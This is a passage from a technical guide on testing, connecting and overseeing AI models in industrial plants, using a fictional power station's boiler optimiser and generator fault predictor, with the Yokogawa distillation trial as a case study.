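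Many data historians save a new value only when a measurement has moved by a set amount. If that amount is 0.5 mm/s for vibration, a slow rise appears as a flat line with occasional steps. A stuck sensor also gives a flat line, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from the file alone. Mismatched clocks also distort the data. If the steam sensor's clock runs two minutes ahead of the fuel meter's, the temperature seems to respond later than it really does, and the model learns that the boiler responds more slowly than it does.

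Labels, which show a model what happened at a given time, usually come from maintenance records that people wrote for other purposes. Suppose a bearing failed on 3 March and the technician closed the work order on 20 March. A developer who takes the second date as the failure will label the 30 days before it "about to fail", although for 17 of those days the machine was standing still or had a new bearing. Parts that a crew replaced as a precaution are harder to label, because nobody knows whether they would have failed. It is safer to leave them out, because if the developer labels them healthy, the model may learn to ignore the signs that worried the crew.

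CISA says this kind of curation takes the operator's expertise, and that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture. For example, a well-run station has hardly any records of dangerously hot steam. The supplier can add simulated records, but CISA warns against depending on synthetic data, so they should be clearly marked as simulated in the ledger.

Anyone who can write to the training computers can undo all this work. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for each stage of an AI system's life, lists the evaluation process among the things to protect during development. An intruder, or a developer under pressure to meet a deadline, could make a bad model pass by editing the test records. The people who train the optimiser should therefore not be able to change its test records. The training computers also hold years of the station's readings, so the supplier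 should restrict access to them as tightly as the station restricts access to its historian.

Once a version is ready, the supplier signs it. A program computes the hash of the model file and combines it with the supplier's private key to make a signature. The optimiser's server holds the matching public key. Before loading the model, the server recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If a single byte has changed, the check fails and the server keeps the old version.

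Signing only the model file is not enough. The optimiser also relies on a small program that scales the sensor readings, and one altered constant there would ruin the output of a genuine model. The supplier can instead sign a list that contains the hashes of the model, the scaling program, the training data and the test report. Nobody can then present the test report for version 2.0 as the report for version 2.1. The server should repeat the check at every restart, because an intruder could swap the file after installation. RAND lists signing and version control at all four of its stages, from design to operation.

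### The bill of materials

The signed list is useful to a computer, but the operator also needs a product description that people can read. For ordinary software, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out the minimum fields. CISA published it on 29 July and says it replaces an older list from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency.

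The additions for AI come from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cyber agencies. It sorts these voluntary additions into seven clusters: the bill itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. The elements below seem the most useful for the generator model, and the entries are invented.

| Element | What it covers | Possible entry for the generator model |
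|---|---|---|
| System data flow | Links between components and with outside services | Historian to vendor's cloud, outbound only |
| System data usage | How the system processes data, which may include using them to improve the model | Vendor retrains monthly on customers' readings |
| Model producer | Companies that trained or fine-tuned the model | OT vendor; another company for the base model |
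| Model description | Capabilities, known weaknesses and lineage | Descends from version 3; unreliable below 40% load |
| Model hash value | Fingerprint of the weights or model file | A string of characters |
| Generation context | The point in the product's life at which somebody compiled the bill | After build |
| Author signature | Signature of whoever compiled the bill | OT vendor's AI team |

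An accurate data flow entry would have helped the SANS respondents who didn't know whether their AI could write back. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice for US water utilities, makes a similar point about seeing which external services an AI tool depends on. A small waterworks could ask for the data flow entry first and leave the rest for later.

The hash is less useful for a cloud model than for the optimiser, because the station never receives the generator model's file and so can't compute the hash itself. It has to rely on the hash the vendor reports, but it can compare two successive bills and ask what changed if the hashes differ.

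### The range in which the model is valid

The supplier's last task before testing is to define the conditions under which enough data supports the model. Sheh and Stanley call these conditions "verified regions of validity".

A minimum and maximum for each input aren't enough, because they don't show which combinations of inputs the records cover. The optimiser's records may cover loads from 40% to 100%, and boilers from clean to heavily sooted, yet contain no hour that combines low load with heavy soot. Five inputs, each divided into ten bands, give 100,000 combinations. A year of one-minute readings gives 525,600 records, but if the station mostly runs near full load, nearly all of them may fall into a few hundred combinations.

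The supplier could list every combination of operating conditions with at least 500 records, spread over several days. In any other conditions, the optimiser would return to 540 °C and alert the control room. This would make it less useful at first, and a salesperson may object. The list would grow as the station collects more data, though a major repair to the boiler can make much of it obsolete at once.

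### Five stages of testing

CISA tells operators to start on dedicated test equipment, where they can repeat crude tests quickly, and to use more realistic hardware before moving to production. The coloured lights in Liu and colleagues' sorting demonstration were one such crude test. The station's models need five stages.

The cheapest stage of testing is a replay, in which the model processes old records as if they were arriving live. The training records must all be older than the test records. If the developer picks test records at random, a reading from 10:00 may go into training and an almost identical one from 10:01 into the test, so the model scores well by recognising it. Training on records from 2016 to 2023 and testing on those from 2024 and 2025 avoids this. The generator model also needs a gap of at least 30 days between the two periods, because a label from late December depends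 on whether the machine failed in January.

A test set becomes less reliable as a supplier reuses it to compare versions of a model. If the supplier tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. The station can guard against this by withholding its most recent year of records and testing the chosen version on them once.

Replaying old records can show how many past failures the generator model would have caught. It reveals much less about the optimiser, because the records only show how the boiler responded to the old setpoints.

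A simulator can supply the missing response by calculating what the steam would do after each new setpoint, so the engineers can see whether the optimiser and the PLC together make the temperature swing. They can also freeze a sensor's reading or halve the load within a minute, tests that nobody would run on a working boiler. But the simulator contains only the physics its builders included, so the engineers should first check that it reproduces a few real upsets from the historian. Even then, it may omit details that only the station's staff know about, such as a thin section of tube.

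In the third stage, hardware in the loop, the engineers connect a real PLC and the optimiser's real server to the simulator, which sends them the signals a boiler would send. This test exposes faults in timing, units and number formats, such as a control-system update that changes the unit of a pressure reading. The engineers should unplug the server's network cable while it is writing a setpoint, and send a setpoint of 560 °C to confirm that the control system refuses it. CISA suggests virtual controllers as a faster substitute when physical effects don't matter. It also advises operators to find out whether a vendor's own tests depended on particular operating systems or protocols, since a system that passes on one version may fail on another. The boiler is still simulated, so its behaviour is only as accurate as the simulator's physics.

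In shadow mode, the model runs on live data but nothing acts on its output. This exposes late and missing readings that may have been cleaned up in old records. Experienced control-room operators can also compare the optimiser's choices with their own, but they can't see how the boiler would have responded if the PLC had followed the optimiser's choices. The generator model only advises planners, so shadow mode tests nearly everything except how they react to a warning.

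In limited live use, the optimiser starts to set the temperature, perhaps only between 538 and 542 °C and only while extra staff are present. This gives the first real evidence of fuel savings. The station should switch at random between the optimiser and its table of setpoints, because a before-and-after comparison might mix the optimiser's effects with those of a mild spring.

Small savings take a long time to confirm. The number of days needed on each setting is roughly 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of daily fuel use per unit of electricity and δ is the saving. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real saving. If σ is 1% and δ is 0.3%, the station needs about 175 days on each setting, almost a year in total. The station could reasonably accept version 2 without proof of its extra 0.3%, provided that it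 passes the wear limit, but a month's trial would be too short to justify paying the supplier a bonus for that saving. Even a live trial lasting almost a year probably won't include the rare events that matter most for safety.

### What to repeat after retraining

The NSA calls for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. How much testing to repeat depends on what has changed.

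| Stage | Model retrained on newer records | New inputs or model design | Major boiler repair | Control-system update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks and valid range | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat with records from after the repair | Check names and units of inputs |
| Replay | Repeat on the newest records | Repeat | Repeat once there are enough new records | Skip |
| Simulation | Repeat | Repeat | Correct the simulator, then repeat | Repeat if the PLC's program changed |
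| Hardware in the loop | Test loading and fallback only | Repeat | Skip | Repeat |
| Shadow mode | A few weeks beside the old version | Repeat in full | Repeat in full | A few days |
| Limited live use | Shortened | Repeat in full | Repeat in full | Shortened |

Running the old and new versions side by side saves a lot of work because the engineers only need to study the hours when they disagree. The first column applies only if the new records resemble the old ones. If the valid range has moved noticeably, the engineers should treat the update as a new design.

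### How many alarms are real

A model can pass all five stages even if most of its alarms send technicians to healthy machines. Suppose the operator extends predictive maintenance to 200 pumps, fans and motors, and the model checks each one daily. Each machine develops a fault on average once every 1,000 days. The model detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of its checks on healthy machines.

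On an average day there are 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 faults, and the model catches 0.19 of them. The other 199.8 machines produce 199.8 × 0.01 = 2.0 false alarms. So only 0.19 of 2.19 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is pd/(pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that a machine has a new fault, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

Over a year, the planners get about 730 false alarms and 69 real ones, and the model misses about four faults. At two hours per inspection, the false alarms take up most of one technician's working year. Whether that is too much depends on what a fault costs. It may be justified for a pump whose failure stops the station, but excessive for a ventilation fan.

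| Change | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 2.00 | 9% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 0.20 | 2.00 | 9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 49% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1%, detection to 70% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 41% |
| Model checks only the 20 most worn machines (one fault per 200 machine-days) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 32% |
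| Alarm needs two positive checks in a row, with independent errors | 0.18 | 0.02 | 90% |
| Alarm needs two in a row, but half the false positives persist | 0.18 | 1.00 | 15% |

Detecting every fault would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false, because nearly all the machines are healthy and the false-positive rate applies to every healthy machine. Lowering that rate reduces the share a great deal, though a stricter threshold usually misses more faults. Restricting the model to worn machines also reduces it, but ignores the half of all faults that occur in other machines.

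Requiring two positive checks in a row, a day apart, will probably prevent false alarms caused by a random flicker in the data, but not those caused by a loose sensor, which will still be loose the next day. The rule also delays every true warning by a day, which is harmless if a bearing takes weeks to fail.

CISA advises operators to know a system's expected false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. Operators can't do this with a supplier's accuracy figure alone, because it combines both kinds of error. If only 0.1% of checks warrant an alarm, a model that never raised one would still be 99.9% accurate.

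### Why testing alone can't justify a safety role

Testing can only give an upper bound on a failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this p is close to 3/n.

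The amount of testing needed for maintenance warnings is manageable. Shadow mode on the 200 machines can establish a false-positive rate below 0.1% in 15 days, if the model raises no false alarm in 3,000 checks of healthy machines. It takes much longer to establish that the model misses fewer than 5% of faults. The model must detect 60 faults in a row, which means 300 days at 0.2 faults a day. In practice, both periods need to be longer, since checks of the same pump on consecutive days are hardly independent.

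A safety role is far more demanding. Suppose a function may fail dangerously no more than once per million hours. In IEC 61508, that limit is the border between the two lowest safety integrity levels for a function in continuous use, so it isn't an extreme requirement. Showing by testing that the function meets it takes three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one unit. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

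A hundred identical units could finish the test in three and a half years, but only if nobody changed the model, because retraining restarts the count of operating hours. If the supplier retrains the model every month, a single unit never accumulates more than about 730 hours on one version, which is too few to rule out one failure every 240 hours.

Supporters of AI in safety functions can fairly reply that nobody tests an ordinary safety controller for 340 years either. Its certificate rests largely on logic simple enough to inspect and on known failure rates for its parts. A trained model has no comparable logic to inspect. Liu and colleagues suggest converting AI-written control programs into formal models, so that a tool can check their timing and which states they can reach. This could work because a program can be analysed after the AI has written it, but it helps much less with a large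 neural network that makes the decisions itself. Supporters' other replies propose a different kind of evidence in place of operating hours.

Simulation can produce the test hours quickly. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running at a hundred times real speed, simulate three million hours of operation in 30 hours. However, those hours only bound the failure rate inside the simulator. Suppose the real boiler meets some condition that the simulator lacks once every 10,000 hours, and the model fails dangerously in a tenth of those cases. The model would then fail dangerously once per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the limit, and no amount of further simulation would reveal these failures.

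With redundancy, two models check each other. If each fails once per 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once per million hours. Each model then needs 3,000 failure-free hours of testing, or about four months. But two models trained on data from the same historian and reading the same sensors will share some of their mistakes. If 5% of failures are common to both, the pair fails together once per 20,000 hours, which is 50 times the limit of one failure per million hours. Testing the pair to rule out shared failures would again take three million hours.

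A separate safety system is the most convincing protection against dangerous errors by the AI optimiser. Suppose the optimiser would dangerously overheat the steam once per 1,000 hours, and the conventional safety system fails to act once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Dangerous overheating would then occur once per million hours, but tests of the AI model would only need to support the figure of once per 1,000 hours.

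If the optimiser placed one demand on the safety system every 1,000 hours, the turbine would trip almost nine times a year, which no station would tolerate. IEC 61508 also applies its lighter low-demand rules only to functions that have to act no more than once a year. Showing by testing that the optimiser stays below that rate takes three years without a demand, though the setpoint limits from the threat model reduce the testing needed. The calculation also fails if the optimiser and the safety system share a temperature sensor that reads low.

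A separate safety system can justify running a plant that uses AI. That justification assumes the AI will sometimes fail, so it cannot also qualify the AI as the safety system. For now, the safer design is to give the model no credit for reducing risk in the safety calculation.

### The Yokogawa trial

For 35 days in early 2022, an AI system built by Yokogawa, a large maker of control systems, controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant owned by JSR. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the test, which Yokogawa (2022) called a world first.

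The AI controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Here the boiling points were close together, making separation difficult. The AI had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the process suddenly, and conventional automatic control hadn't worked, so staff had been adjusting two valves by hand. Unlike the station's optimiser, the AI moved the valves directly.

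The project took 18 months, most of it preparation. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the model in it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a score. The companies then ran the model on past operating data, looking especially at how it handled problems. Next they used live data to check stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later customer story, adds that control-room operators typed the AI's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves during this stage. This is a useful step between shadow mode and live use because the plant responds to the model while a person can still refuse each command.

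For the live test, the companies connected the AI to the existing control system, kept the interlocks and other safety functions, and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. JSR assessed safety from the plant's side, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system. This division of work resembles the one at the fictional station. The published account doesn't mention hardware-in-the-loop testing or a replay of data split by time.

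The AI ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February. The companies reported that all the product met its standards and that staff essentially only had to monitor. According to the customer story, though, a manager received several phone calls from control-room operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. He had few worries himself, since the plant had safety instruments and could return to ordinary control at any time.

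The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported stable control through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and 40% less steam use than under manual control. The baseline was operators working two valves by hand, so a plant with good automatic control should save less. All these results come from the vendor and its customer, and neither published the underlying data.

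The accounts also conflict on robustness. The 2023 announcement lists one benefit as being able to keep using the same model after crews modified the plant during the shutdown. According to the customer story, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both can be true if the old model would have kept working and the companies chose to improve it anyway. But then most of the year's record comes from the new version, and there is little evidence that the old one worked in the modified plant.

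By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a dangerous failure can't rule out a rate of one every 280 hours. A full year without one, on a single version, would raise that interval to about 2,900 hours. The trial is good evidence that AI can control a difficult process for a long time with conventional protection around it, but very weak evidence about how the process would fare without that protection, which the companies never investigated.

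Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger scale. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company again trained them in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's main control system that includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Operators who buy it will still need to test any model they run on their own process.

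## Connecting the model to the plant and running it

Once a model has passed its tests, it needs a connection to receive plant data and, if it has write-back, another to send commands. An intruder may be able to use either connection, and either can fail, so the operator has to decide how the plant will run without the model before connecting it.

### Three ways to connect

A model that only gives advice is safest when data can leave the plant but nothing can come back in. CISA recommends this for AI in general, with one-way transfers and audited buffers where data pass to business networks. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, by the UK cyber agency NCSC and seven partners, gives a more detailed design. The operator uses a one-way transfer to copy the historian into a buffer network between the plant and the office, and outside systems query only the copy. At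 the fictional station, a program in the buffer network would send the agreed readings from that copy to the generator model's cloud.

An outbound connection can still carry data back into the plant, because under most internet protocols the receiving computer sends replies. An intruder in the vendor's cloud could use those replies to attack the program that reads them. A data diode prevents this with hardware that can carry a signal in only one direction, so a configuration mistake can't reopen the return path. But NCSC warns that a diode only enforces direction. It will pass confidential files outwards as readily as vibration readings. It also blocks acknowledgements, so the sending program should number each batch to let the receiver spot gaps.

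The planners read the predictions on the vendor's website, from office computers. If the link fails, the boiler and generator carry on as before. The main danger is that planners see no new warnings and assume the equipment is healthy, so the website should show the time of the last reading it received. Losing one day of a 30-day warning hardly matters, but a three-week outage could leave too little time to order a bearing.

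The optimiser's model instead runs on a server at the station, so commands travel a short distance, readings can stay on site, and an internet failure delays only updates and support. However, the supplier's maintenance access gives attackers a new path to a server that can write setpoints. If the link between the server and the control system fails, the PLC holds the last setpoint it received. A setpoint chosen for full load may be unsuitable when the station drops to half load an hour later. The control system should therefore expect a regular signal from the optimiser and switch to the station's table of setpoints if several in a row go missing.

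Some suppliers prefer to run such a model in their own cloud and send the setpoints back. This suits a small plant with nobody to look after a server, and the supplier can maintain one copy for all its customers. But an intruder in the supplier's systems could send commands to all of those customers' plants. Over a slow link, a setpoint chosen for the conditions at 10:00 may also arrive at 10:20, so every command needs a timestamp and an expiry time, and the control system should discard expired commands.

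| Pattern | Main benefit | New attack path | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pushed out through a buffer or diode | Nobody outside can reach the controls through it | False or missing predictions; theft of the exported data | Advice stops; the process is unaffected |
| Model hosted on site | Short delays; works without the internet | Supplier's remote access and updates | Internet link: support waits. Link to controls: last setpoint stays until fallback starts |
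| Vendor cloud with a return path | Little equipment or expertise needed on site | Intruder at the vendor can send commands to many plants | Setpoints stop or arrive late; the plant needs an immediate fallback |

The third pattern is hard to justify for the optimiser, which the station can host itself. If a waterworks wants one pumping schedule a day, having someone read it on a website and type it in is better than an automatic return path. This takes a few minutes a day and leaves no electronic route from the cloud to the pumps.

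NCSC also asks operators to write a business case for every connection, naming a senior person who owns the risk. The business case should record any new dependency, such as a business system whose failure would stop the physical process. These dependencies are easy to miss with AI, because a plant may run for years before its staff discover that the model has to contact a licence server every month.

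### What zero trust requires of vendors

In its zero-trust guide of April 2026, CISA calls remote access a major weakness in OT and strongly recommends sending all remote users through a jump host, a hardened computer that sits in the buffer network and is the only way in. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, but any operator can apply it.

Suppose the AI supplier's technician needs to look at a fault on the optimiser's server. She asks for access, and the station's security team opens it from 14:00 to 16:00 for that server alone. She logs in to the jump host with a password and a second factor. The jump host connects her to the server using a credential from a protected store, records the session and sends the recording outside the plant network so that she can't alter it. Access closes at 16:00, even if she hasn't finished. A thief with her password would also need the second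 factor, would have to log in while access was open, and could still reach only that server.

These controls are most useful when an engineer watches the session live and can stop it before it does damage, since a recording can only be reviewed afterward. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that at an industry event in December, Walid Dimachkie of the access-control company Appgate advised agencies to assume that contractors' devices are already compromised. He also wanted staff to be able to end any session immediately. Another speaker, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, recommended registering contractors locally in advance, because a cloud login service does not work when the plant has lost its connection. Both companies sell products for this purpose, but the advice applies to any vendor's product.

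CISA accepts that old equipment may not support any of this. It prefers technical controls to manual ones, but at a minimum the operator must have some way to limit and monitor third-party access. A small waterworks could meet this requirement by keeping the modem unplugged until a vendor calls.

NSA published its own sheet on zero trust for OT on 8 October 2026. It is mainly for defence and national security systems, though NSA says it also applies to people who protect critical infrastructure elsewhere. MeriTalk reports no deadline for adopting it.

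A jump host controls people. It does nothing about the commands that the optimiser sends from its own account.

### Checks between the AI and the controller

Those commands need their own check. Suppose a heater holds the water entering the boiler at 180 °C, and the operator later lets the optimiser set this temperature too. The heater's equipment limit is 195 °C, its normal band is 175 to 190 °C, and the setpoint may change by at most 0.5 °C a minute.

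The PLC stores two values, a requested setpoint and an active one. The optimiser's account can write only to the first. This uses a control that CISA lists in its zero-trust guide, separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. A short program in the PLC examines each request before it changes the active value:

1. It refuses anything that isn't a single recent number in the expected unit.
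2. It rejects a number above the equipment limit.
3. It holds a number outside the normal band until a control-room operator approves it.
4. It moves the active setpoint towards an accepted number no faster than the permitted rate.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| 205 °C | Rejected, because it exceeds 195; the active setpoint stays at 180 |
| 193 °C | Flagged for approval, because it lies above the normal band but below the limit |
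| 188 °C | Accepted; the setpoint rises by 8 °C at 0.5 °C a minute, which takes 16 minutes |

The first step resembles the validation that NCSC suggests placing in front of a PLC, which passes only messages that match a known good pattern. The second step needs a limit that allows for overshoot and sensor error. If the metal is damaged at 198 °C, the temperature can overshoot by 2 °C, and the sensor can be wrong by 1 °C, then the highest safe setpoint is 195 °C. Entering 198 °C as the limit would leave no margin for either.

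The rate limit should apply only to the AI. Cooling the water from 190 to 180 °C at 0.5 °C a minute takes 20 minutes, which is too slow for a control-room operator who has just seen a leak.

These checks have to be outside the AI supplier's control, and not only because of intruders. A routine update could reset the limits by accident. A supplier that earns a share of the fuel saving loses money each time the program blocks a request, so it has a motive to widen the band. And if the supplier's engineers misread the heater's manual and believe that the limit is 205 °C, they will build the same error into both the model and the checks. The station's control engineers should write the limits from the equipment documents, and any change to the PLC's program should require a second login factor.

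Even correct limits on each setpoint allow some harmful combinations. The optimiser might set the water to 175 °C and the steam to 545 °C, both within their limits. Colder water makes the boiler burn more fuel for each tonne of steam, so the tubes nearest the flames run hotter than the steam temperature suggests. Together the two settings could overheat metal that neither would harm alone. The engineers can add a rule that the steam setpoint may not exceed 540 °C while the water is below 180 °C. This works for two setpoints, but ten have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody will think of every bad combination, which is a good reason to give an AI few things to control.

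The optimiser could also move the water between 176 and 189 °C all day. Each swing up or down takes 26 minutes, so the heater would go through about 27 full cycles a day. Repeated expansion and contraction cracks metal. A cap on total movement per day prevents this. False sensor readings are harder to handle, because a reasonable setpoint does harm if the water is 10 °C hotter than the sensor reading.

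CISA suggests that mature operators can shift from thresholds on setpoints towards anomaly detection, which may catch more subtle faults. Adding the detector while keeping the thresholds would be safer. An attacker can fool a detector by changing a few readings, as the experiments at waterworks showed, but false readings won't make the PLC accept a setpoint of 205 °C.

### When human approval works

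The request for 193 °C goes to a person. CISA wants operators to limit AI's active control of a plant unless a human is in the loop, and expects human oversight to catch errors and keep people in practice. Whether oversight does this depends heavily on what the person is asked to do.

Approval works well for the generator model because planners have weeks to get a second opinion on a warning. The control-room operator who sees the request for 193 °C has a few minutes and a screen full of other information, and may have no measurement to check the request against that the optimiser hasn't already used.

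Experiments on automation give reason to doubt that approval is reliable under such conditions. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people watch an automated monitoring system while doing two other tasks by hand. They detected roughly four-fifths of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but about a third when it was constant. People whose only task was to monitor the system did well in both cases. Competing work, which is common in control rooms, seems to have been a large part of the problem.

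People also accept wrong advice when the evidence against it is in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who used the instruments alone. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. Trained control-room staff may do better, and they have more to lose, but they also work with the same system for years and so have far longer to get used to it being right.

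If the optimiser sent every setpoint for approval, at one every five minutes, an operator would receive 96 requests in an eight-hour shift. Checking them properly, at three minutes each, would take nearly five hours. Operators would soon start clicking to approve without checking. If only setpoints outside the normal band needed approval, and there were two of those in a shift, proper checks would take six minutes.

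A request that nobody answers should expire and leave the setpoint unchanged, so that a busy operator never approves a change by default. The screen should show the reason for the request and at least one reading that the model didn't use. Staff also need clear authority to refuse. During the Yokogawa trial, control-room operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, and a plant should settle that question before the first shift.

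A record showing that staff approved 100% of requests could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking. The station can find out which by putting some wrong recommendations into its training simulator sessions and counting how many the staff accept.

Skill loss is a slower problem. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If boilers are similar, staff will remember how to set a temperature but may struggle to work out which sensor is faulty. Practice should therefore include diagnosis. CISA suggests training teams to check AI outputs against other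 sources, including their own senses.

### Watching for drift

CISA's example of monitoring uses statistical process control, a factory method for separating a real change from ordinary variation, usually with a control chart.

Suppose the optimiser also predicts the temperature of the boiler tubes an hour ahead. Every hour, a program subtracts the prediction from the measured value. While the model is working properly, these errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The chart plots the mean of each day's 24 errors. If the errors are independent, that mean has a standard deviation of 1.5/√24, or about 0.31 °C, and the usual limits are three standard deviations from zero, at about ±0.92 °C. The daily mean of a model that is working properly would cross these limits on 0.27% of days, or about once a year.

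| Day | Mean error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 °C | Within limits |
| 2 | −0.3 °C | Within limits |
| 3 | +0.1 °C | Within limits |
| 4, first day after a tube repair | +0.7 °C | Within limits |
| 5 | +0.8 °C | Within limits |
| 6 | +1.1 °C | Outside limits; engineers investigate |

Errors of 1 or 2 °C are normal, so the hourly readings on day 6 may all look normal. The daily average shows the change because averaging mostly cancels random errors but not a steady one.

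The weak point is the assumption that hourly errors are independent. A boiler changes slowly, so if the prediction is 2 °C too low at 09:00, it will probably still be too low at 10:00. Suppose that errors one hour apart have a correlation of 0.8, falling to 0.64 at two hours and 0.51 at three. The 24 readings then carry about as much information as three independent ones. The daily mean has a standard deviation of about 0.83 °C instead of 0.31 °C, and a healthy model crosses the 0.92 °C limit on about one day in four. With so many false alarms, the engineers would soon switch the chart off. Taking a reading every minute wouldn't help much, because the errors would be even more strongly correlated.

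The remedy is to set the limits from how much the daily means vary over a couple of healthy months, which here would move them to about ±2.5 °C. This fixes the false alarms but makes the chart much less sensitive. A steady drift of 1 °C would cross the limit that assumes independence on 60% of days but the corrected one on only 4%, so it might go unnoticed for a month. A second chart of weekly means helps, since its corrected limit is about 1.0 °C and the same drift would cross it roughly every other week.

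When the chart raises an alarm, the engineers should check the sensor before they ask for a new model. A failing sensor produces the same pattern as drift, and retraining on its readings would build the fault into the next version.

The generator model can't have a chart like this, because the generator may fail only once in ten years, which leaves almost no errors to plot. CISA's example instead uses the chart to find outliers in the model's predictions. That would show a sudden jump after a bad update, but the station still depends on its inspections to find a model that has been consistently wrong since installation.

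### Updates and rollback

CISA wants every change to OT to go through a formal process, with reviews of the change's engineering, safety, operational and maintenance effects, and full system backups immediately before and after it. The process is deliberately slow, so if a supplier releases a model every month, the station may install only every third one.

The supplier delivers the new version of the optimiser to the buffer network, and the server checks its signature and installs it beside the old version. After the repeat tests, the engineers switch to it during the day, at a steady load, with the supplier's staff available. They keep the old version ready for several weeks.

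Rolling back to an earlier model may require restoring its scaling program, its list of inputs and the names those inputs had in the control system, as well as the model file. The engineers should carry out a full rollback once on the test equipment and time it. If it takes six hours, it is too slow for an emergency, and the control room needs a faster measure.

Rolling back to the previous version can also be a mistake. If a crew has replaced boiler tubes since that version was trained, it no longer matches the boiler. If the update fixed a security flaw, the rollback brings the flaw back. In both cases the station should return to its table of setpoints instead.

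The station can't roll back the generator model, because only the vendor can change what runs in the vendor's cloud. But the station can log the model's version number with each prediction, so that it can trace a sudden change in the warnings to an update.

Security fixes sometimes can't wait for the next outage. CISA advises operators to patch remote-access systems and devices at the edge of the network more often than other systems, and to isolate a vulnerable system when they can't patch it promptly. Isolating the optimiser means disconnecting its server and going back to the table of setpoints.

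### Returning to conventional control

The fallback to the table should start automatically when the optimiser's signal stops, when too many of its requests fail the checks, or when the drift chart shows an unexplained change. Any control-room operator should also be able to start it with one button. The table of setpoints has to be stored in the control system, since a copy on the optimiser's server would be unavailable if that server failed.

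Switching control from the AI to the PLC can upset the process. If the water is at 189 °C and the table's value is 180 °C, the PLC should move there gradually unless someone needs it faster. A person should always decide whether to return control to the AI, because otherwise a loose cable could make the plant switch back and forth repeatedly.

NCSC asks whether an operator has a clear and tested procedure for manual work, and the SANS survey suggests that many plants could not run by hand for long. The station could run without the optimiser for one eight-hour shift a month, which is about 1% of its operating time and would lose about 1% of the fuel saving. These shifts would show whether the table still suits the boiler and whether each crew still knows how to use it. The crews should take turns so that they all get practice.

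### Incidents when the vendor holds the logs

Suppose a bearing in the generator fails without warning. The station's records show that it sent the usual readings and received the usual predictions that nothing was wrong. The vendor knows which version of the model was running and what data it received. The cloud host knows who logged in to the computers. Records from all three are needed to determine whether the model was wrong or an intruder suppressed the warning, but the station has no contract with the cloud host.

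NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, describes this problem from the point of view of people who respond to such incidents. It summarises a workshop on 14 May that drew more than 400 participants and followed from the US government's AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quoted the plan to participants as calling for planning to minimise the harm AI failures do to critical services. According to ExecutiveGov, the participants noted that vendors, resellers and cloud hosts may control both the technical records and the means of repair, and that how an organisation bought its AI can limit what it gets to see. They wanted contracts to cover audit rights, evidence and notification.

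The participants also warned that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. This applies more to language models and agents than to the station's two systems. A predictive model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so an investigator can replay a decision, but only with both the exact input and the exact version of the model.

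Agents are also harder to contain. ExecutiveGov reports that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several tools and services, so responders may have to revoke its credentials and permissions. If the planners' maintenance assistant can order parts, send email and open work orders, the station needs a list of the accounts it uses before an incident.

NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61. It is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk, which adds that the plan has no deadlines. The split makes sense on paper, but the station won't know on the first night which part it needs. Its first steps have to suit an attack and a malfunction equally:

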